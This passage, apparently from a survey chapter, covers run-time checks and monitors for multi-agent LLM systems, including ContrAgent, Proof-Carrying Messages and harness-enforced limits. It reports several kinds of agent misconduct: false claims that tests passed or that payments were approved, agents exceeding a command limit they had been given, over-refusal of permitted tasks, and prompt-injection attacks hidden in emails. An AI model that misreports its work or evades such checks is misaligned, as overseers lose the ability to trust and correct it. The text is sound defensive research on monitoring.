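Agents also pass work to one another in files, and a damaged file can look like a valid one. In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) corrupted the input files for ten biological data analyses and read the traces to see whether one agent noticed. It recognised the corruption in seven, but with so few tasks the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 40% to 89%. In two of the ten tasks, it also used a decoy file that it should have ignored. With clean inputs, the best agents completed more than 90% of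 the required steps, so an agent that can finish a workflow may still miss bad data.

### What surviving the injected faults does not show

A system can survive a fault without detecting it. Zhou and colleagues compared three layouts under the same faults. In the flat layout, the agent that collected the evidence sent it both to a verifier and directly to the agent that made the final decision. In the other two layouts, the evidence had only one route.

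| Layout | Success with injected faults |
|---|---|
| Flat | 53.0% |
| Sequential | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | 3.2% |

The faults did not affect the direct copy in the flat layout, so agents in that layout often succeeded because they still had the right evidence. Their success does not show that they could recognise the wrong evidence. If the collecting agent had made the mistake before sending anything, both copies would have contained it.

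The low scores partly reflect how Zhou and colleagues defined success. For some tasks, a run succeeded only if its final answer rested on evidence that had arrived properly. One run gave the expected answer but counted as a failure because three required evidence fields were missing. This rule is sensible for testing a contract, but it means the scores don't measure what share of users would have received a wrong answer.

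The effect of a fault also depends on where it occurs. In website administration tasks, the sequential and hierarchical layouts succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs after losing a tool's result, but in none after losing the evidence sent for verification. An agent that lost a tool's result could often fetch it again. For one model, 74 of the 82 runs that later obtained the data succeeded, and all 28 that did not obtain it failed. A team that tests only one handoff will miss such differences.

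Results for one layout may not transfer to another system whose layout has the same name, either. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* found that hierarchical teams lost the least performance, 5.5% compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. In those teams, one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other. The hierarchical layout of Zhou and colleagues had one supervisor and one worker, with no second agent to correct a message. The faults also differed, since one experiment made agents write mistakes and the other damaged messages in transit.

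If the ordering agent handles a damaged tax basis correctly in all 20 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, because an agent with that failure rate would pass all 20 tests about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 5% takes about 60 tests without a failure. These figures apply only to that fault and to messages like those in the test.

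Faults can also occur together. The transport contract gives the tax basis in a field and again in the user's own words. An agent may recover when either copy is missing but fail when both are, and tests that damage one clause at a time would not catch that failure. The team should add a test that removes both copies, which the agent passes by asking the user for the tax basis.

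## Checking messages while the system runs

Tests before launch cover only the messages a team thought of. A run-time check examines the actual message, or the action an agent proposes after reading it, before the action takes effect. The table orders six checks by how much each can establish.

| What the check establishes | Who performs it | Cost | Faults that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The structure is valid | The receiving harness, using a schema | Negligible | False values, and conditions that have no required field |
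| Values and units obey the rules | Ordinary code | Negligible to run, but somebody has to write the rules | Plausible wrong values |
| Constraints are unchanged since the source | The harness, using a stored copy of the request | Negligible for exact copies, a model call for reworded ones | Conditions the user never stated, or that the receiver ignores |
| Steps happen in the right order | A monitor that sees every tool call | Typically under a millisecond per call | Wrong content in the right order |
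| Claims have evidence | The receiver, using records the sender cannot write | About a millisecond and several kilobytes per message | Evidence that was true but is out of date |
| Sender and receiver agree on the meaning | The receiver restates the task, and code or a model compares | At least one extra model call | A misunderstanding that both sides share |

A plausible but false value can pass the first two checks. For example, the sourcing model might mark tax as "included" in the 850-euro offer when the carrier quoted the price before tax. Only a comparison with the carrier's quotation would reveal the mistake.

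The third check needs a stored copy of the user's request. If every handoff copies the conditions word for word, the harness can compare hashes, which are short fingerprints that change when the text changes. A hash comparison cannot distinguish harmless rewording from a lost condition. If agents are allowed to tighten a condition, code has to compare the values instead. For example, a limit of 700 euros including tax is stricter than the user's, but a limit of 900 euros before tax would permit an order of 1,080 euros including 20% tax.

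### Constraint records checked before an action

The harness can also check the agent's action against a stored rule, whatever the message contained. To counter constraint drift, Li and colleagues propose turning each critical rule into a signed record. The record holds a hash of the rule's original wording, a condition that software can evaluate, the actions the rule applies to, a priority, an expiry time and a version number. In the transport example, the condition would be that the price with tax is at most 900 euros, and the rule would apply to every booking.

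Before a critical action, the software goes through six questions:

1. Did the agent base its proposal on the current version of the rules?
2. Does the agent hold a valid permission for this task?
3. Do the action's effects stay within that permission?
4. May the information involved go where the action would send it?
5. Does the action satisfy every active rule?
6. Has the agent supplied the required evidence?

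If any answer is no, the software blocks the action. Either way, it logs the decision and the reason, and links each log entry to the previous one by a hash so that later changes to the log are detectable.

In version A, the ordering agent would still read the incomplete message and propose the booking. The software would block the booking because it takes the limit from the record. The first question covers changes during the run, so if the user lowers the limit to 800 euros while the sourcing agent is collecting offers, a proposal based on the old limit fails.

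This guarantees that every critical action that takes place has passed all six checks. The guarantee assumes that nobody can forge a signature or find two texts with the same hash, which is reasonable with standard cryptography. It also assumes that every critical action goes through the check and that the software correctly judges what the action will do, which are harder to ensure. If the ordering agent can also book by email, the booking bypasses the check. If the software does not account for a carrier's surcharge, an order can pass and still exceed the limit. When an action's effect is uncertain, Li and colleagues recommend repairing the action, trying it in an isolated environment or asking a person.

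Their replay of recorded runs tested only disclosure rules and logging, so it provides no evidence about the checks on versions and permissions. They also concede that an instruction such as "be careful with this data" does not translate into a testable condition.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the agent more of the work by requiring it to attach a machine-checkable proof to each tool call that the agreed conditions will hold whatever the tool returns. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and only then makes the call. For example, with a total budget of 2,000 euros, the agent can make payments of any size in any order if it proves that each one, including possible fees, keeps the total within the budget.

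This guarantee holds even for a malicious agent, but only if the formal descriptions of the tools are accurate and the agent has no other way to reach what the contract protects. It also doesn't correct errors in the contract itself, such as a limit wrongly given as 900 euros before tax.

### Temporal rules in ContrAgent

Some rules depend on what happened earlier in the run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls against such rules. It reduces each call to true-or-false statements, such as "the agent calls the booking tool" or "the amount is at most 900". The rules are written in temporal logic, which combines these statements into conditions on the whole run.

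Suppose the ordering agent must not book before the carrier has confirmed the temperature. As a formula, this is

(¬book U confirm) ∨ G ¬book

U means "until" and G means "always". The first half describes runs with no booking until a confirmation arrives, and the second half describes runs with no booking at all. ContrAgent compiles the formula into a finite automaton, a set of states with a fixed next state for each event:

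| Current state | After a confirmation | After a booking | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Confirmed | Violated | Waiting |
| Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Before each tool call runs, the monitor computes which state the call would lead to. If the agent tries to book while the monitor is in the "waiting" state, the call would lead to "violated", so the monitor rejects the call and stays in "waiting". The agent can then get the confirmation and try again.

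The monitor's decision depends on how the team defines "confirm". If the agent only has to call the confirmation tool, the monitor allows the booking even when the carrier answered no. The rule should therefore check the tool's result. It should also check that the carrier that confirmed is the one the agent is about to book. Otherwise, a confirmation from one carrier would permit a booking with another.

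A rule can also require a later step, such as informing the user after every booking. An unfinished run can't violate this rule, because the agent may still send the notice. The monitor therefore keeps the requirement pending, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and records a violation if the agent still doesn't send the notice.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a collection of customer-service tasks in seven fields. The tasks come with written procedures that permit some requests and forbid others. The tests used gemini-2.5-flash, which is no longer current.

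| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model judges every call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With the procedure in its prompt, the model refused many requests that it should have granted, and more of them as procedures got longer. It completed only 18% of permitted tasks with at least ten conditions, while ContrAgent's automata left the success rate at 100%. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, whereas ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

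The same rules did less well on recorded runs, catching 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs by various models and only 54.7% of 95 by gemini-2.5-flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the rules, since correcting the most influential reading of events raised the detection rate only to 75.4%. The 98% may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

In another test, the monitor checked where values came from. It blocked calls that would send something to a recipient who appeared in a tool's output but not in the user's request or among the task's legitimate recipients. In recorded runs of GPT-4o, this lowered the success rate of attacks hidden in emails and web pages from 47.7% to 11.1%, and one fewer ordinary task succeeded. However, the researchers took the legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's own solutions, which a system in real use would not have. The check also cannot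 trace a value once a model has rewritten it.

ContrAgent's verdicts are exact for the rules as written if the harness reports every event faithfully. A language model drafted the rules and people reviewed them, so the experiments do not show how well automatic translation would work without review. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent. The researchers tested single agents and left dividing the rules among several agents to future work.

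### Claims tied to records in Proof-Carrying Messages

An agent may report that a test passed or that a person approved a payment when neither happened. A signature on the message does not expose the false report, because it only identifies the sender. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes Proof-Carrying Messages, in which a claim comes with records that the sending agent cannot write.

The records come from a separate service, the signer, which holds the keys and keeps a log of the agent's tool calls. For important calls, another program runs the tool and reports the result to the signer, so the agent never handles the report. When the agent later claims that the tests passed, it attaches the matching record. The receiver checks that the record belongs to the log and supports the claim.

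The log is a Merkle tree, so this check is short. The signer hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value is left, and signs that value. To show that a record is in a log of 1,000 entries, the sender needs only about ten hashes, and the receiver does not have to see the other entries.

Each claim is marked proven if a record from someone other than the agent establishes it, unproven if there is no evidence or only the agent's own report, and failed if the evidence is invalid or does not support the claim. The receiver may read an unproven claim but should treat it as the sender's unverified statement.

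Linking a record to a claim takes care because agents name their own calls. An agent could name a call that reads a file "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and then present the approval as permission for a refund. The protocol therefore requires three linked records: the decision about the call, the request for approval, and the person's answer. The receiver can also require the approval to cover the exact tool and arguments. Ghosh added this option after an early test in which the protocol accepted approval of a smaller payment as approval of a larger one.

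The benchmark contains 926 messages from real runs, including 712 false ones and 83 ordinary honest ones.

| Messages | Accepted | Accepted as unproven | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 712 false | 10 | 76 | 626 |
| 83 honest | 69 | 12 | 2 |

All ten false claims that were accepted rested on outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing test result even though the code had since changed and the test had then failed. The record was genuine, but a record of an event can't show that nothing has changed since. A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing old evidence or, for files, by checking that the file it holds matches the recorded hash.

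Without such a check, a receiver using plain A2A would accept all 712 false messages. Ghosh's models of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and 712, but he built the models from specifications and did not run the actual software. He also designed the categories of falsehood and corrected the protocol after a first round in which it accepted 23 of 687 false messages, so the final figure of 1.4% comes largely from messages he had already used to improve the protocol.

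A message with one claim was 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times its size without the proof, and the receiver needed about a millisecond to check it. The sender may also have to wait about a second for the log to include a new record.

The guarantee holds only if the signer is honest, its keys stay secret and the programs running the tools report correctly. It covers only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a person approved a call, that the agent reached a particular internet host, and that it wrote a particular file. None of these would establish that the carrier confirmed a temperature below 8 °C. Proof that the sourcing agent reached a host could show that it contacted the carrier's website, but not what the carrier answered.

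### Having the receiver restate the task

Pilots read instructions back to air traffic controllers so that the controller can hear a mistake. Similarly, the ordering agent can state what it will do, and under which conditions, before it acts. The harness then compares this statement with the user's original request. Comparing it only with the message the agent received would miss the error in version A, because the agent would restate "limit 900 euros", which matches the incomplete message.

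A model can copy a phrase and still apply it wrongly, so it is better to ask it for a consequence of the message. The correct answer to "What is the highest price before tax that you would accept?" is 750 euros, but an agent that doesn't know that the limit includes tax will probably answer 900. In the power outage described earlier, the question could have been how much load the substation can carry. The announcement agent's context did not contain the answer, so any figure it gave could have matched the grid agent's only by luck.

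Code can check a restated number against the original, but for free text the sender or another model has to judge whether the restatement means the same thing as the original message, and it may judge wrongly. Each restatement also takes an extra model call and delays the run, so the check is most useful before irreversible actions.

This check misses misunderstandings that the agents share. If the intake agent misread the request and the harness kept only that agent's version, the restatement will match the misreading. The ordering agent may also answer 750 and then book at 850. Before relying on restatements, a team should inject faults and measure how many the restatements reveal, because a fluent restatement is easy to mistake for understanding.

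### State that several agents share

Heng compared ways to keep a team of agents within a shared limit of 20 commands. The task came from TeamBench, a benchmark in which a planner, an executor and a verifier work together. Each set-up had five runs with the same model, gpt-6-sol.

| Set-up | Runs over the limit | Commands run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team that sees the running count | 4 of 5 | Median 29 |
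| Harness refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 and 6 for two agents | 0 of 5 | At most 20 |

Showing the agents their command count reduced the number of commands, but the team still exceeded the limit in 4 of 5 runs. The agents had the limit in their context and ignored it, so this was a reasoning error that a better message would not have prevented. When the harness enforced the limit, the team exceeded it in 0 of 5 runs, and average progress on the task did not fall. Five runs per set-up are few, but the difference in how often the team exceeded the limit is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.024).

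An earlier version of the enforcement had no effect because it tracked an internal ledger instead of the shell commands the teams ran, which numbered between 22 and 67. Anyone who adds such a check should confirm that it counts what the limit applies to.

Heng's second experiment used the telecom part of τ²-bench, in which the agent controls the phone company's systems and a simulated customer controls the phone. In 15 episodes for each set-up, Heng let the agent complete a change and then silently reversed it. The average score was 0.00 without any guard. It was 0.07 when each tool call was checked against the company's rules, because the calls had been valid when the agent made them and nothing prompted it to look again. With a harness that kept monitoring the completed change, the agent received one notice when the change disappeared. It redid the change every time, and the score was 1.00.

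In a related test, a figure changed after the agent read it but before the agent used it. The checks at each call missed the change in all ten episodes, which still got full marks on the benchmark. The harness detected it in all ten because it recorded the version of everything the agent read and compared the versions before the agent acted. In the transport example, this would detect a change in a carrier's price between the offer and the booking.

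Heng caused these failures deliberately, so the scores do not measure how often they happen. He also notes that any other mechanism that checks the completed change should do equally well. The harness blocked no correct actions in the unaltered control tasks.

### Responding to a violation

When a check fails, the harness can reject the message or action, query the sender again, restore the content from its source, or escalate to a person.

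Rejection is the safe default before an action with outside effects. It has to happen before the tool runs, because hiding the result afterwards does not undo what the tool did. The rejection should name the broken rule and the step that would satisfy it. In one example by Xiao and colleagues, the agent gets a message that the monitor rejected a refund and that the agent has to call the policy check first. An agent may still stop after getting a clear reason. In the healthcare tasks, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not retry after such messages, although it was free to.

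Asking the sender again makes sense if it has the right content but expressed it badly, for instance in invalid JSON or without a unit. If a condition was lost in a handoff but the harness still has it in the original request, restoring it from there is more reliable than asking a model to reconstruct it. The harness should also remove the defective version, or the receiver will have two conflicting versions in its context. Escalation is for questions that no available source can answer, such as one about tax when the request never mentioned it.

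A retry that leaves the wrong belief in place tends to repeat the failure. In the constructed replay example, the ordering agent handled the incomplete message correctly in 15% of runs and the corrected message in 80%. If attempts are independent, the probability that three attempts all fail is 0.85³, or 61%, with the incomplete message and 0.2³, or 0.8%, with the corrected one. Real retries with the incomplete message may fail more often than this, because the agent's context also contains its own wrong conclusion from the earlier attempt. In the Villanova study of failed runs, agents often changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief.

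In Heng's experiment, the model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45 when an event was hidden. Such a drop may be a sign that a retry will not help, and a harness could respond by fetching information or escalating instead. However, the model in those tasks could see that an entry was blacked out. The ordering agent in version A has no indication that information is missing, so it may be fully confident.

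Retries can also defeat a check that uses a model as judge. If the judge wrongly passes a bad message 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, the message has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting through within five attempts. Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this by recording the first verdict. In their example, an agent asks for a second rating of a hotel that scored too low and receives the same rating.

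### False alarms

Every check may also stop sound messages. Suppose a check gives a false alarm on 2% of sound messages and a run contains 50 of them. If the alarms are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The check therefore interrupts 64% of runs in which nothing is wrong. To interrupt only 5% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per message.

The share of runs that the check interrupts depends heavily on whether false alarms occur independently. If the same few runs trigger all of them, for example because one carrier uses an unusual date format, the check may interrupt as few as 2% of runs. In Ghosh's benchmark, the protocol rejected 2 of 83 honest messages (2.4%), and both reported contact with a host that had answered "page not found". A run in which no host gives that answer would not trigger this false alarm.

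Most of a check's alarms can be false even when it is good at finding defects. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages are defective and the check catches 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 990 sound messages, that adds about 20 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its alarms are real. People who receive such alarms will soon start approving messages without reading them.

Running a second check after each alarm reduces false alarms if the two checks make independent mistakes. The false-alarm rate then falls from 2% to 0.04% per message, and the checks interrupt only 2% of runs with 50 sound messages. But if each check catches 90% of defects, the pair catches only 81%, because both must raise an alarm. Repeating a check written in ordinary code changes nothing, because it returns the same result for the same message.

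The checking software may itself be faulty. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) put a layer between negotiating agents to check and repair their offers before delivery. Negotiations with a fixed structure always ended in agreement. Unstructured ones seemed to do much worse until an audit found errors in the parser that detected agreements. After the correction, about 97% of the unstructured negotiations with one of the two models ended in agreement. Each set-up had 30 trials.

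Even a real rule violation may not justify interrupting a run. When Xiao and colleagues applied ContrAgent to recorded customer-service runs, they found that in 97% to 99% of its successful runs, Claude 3.7 had broken a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Enforcing that rule would have interrupted nearly all of those runs. A team can log such violations and reserve blocking for actions that cost money, disclose information or cannot be undone.

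### A sound message followed by a bad inference

In version B, the message has a valid structure, correct values and the user's own words. The steps come in the right order, the carrier's confirmation is genuine, and the ordering agent may have restated the limit correctly. The agent then compares 850 with 900 and wrongly decides to book. No check of the message can catch this error, because the agent makes it after reading the message.

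Calculating the price with tax in code would prevent this booking, but it would not prevent a wrong decision that depends on judgement or on information the harness lacks. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction whose rules make it best for each agent to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. One model did so in all 30 trials, while the other bid close to that value but matched it in only 3.3% of them. A program that saw only the bids could not have identified the wrong ones, because a bid below the agent's true value is still a valid message.
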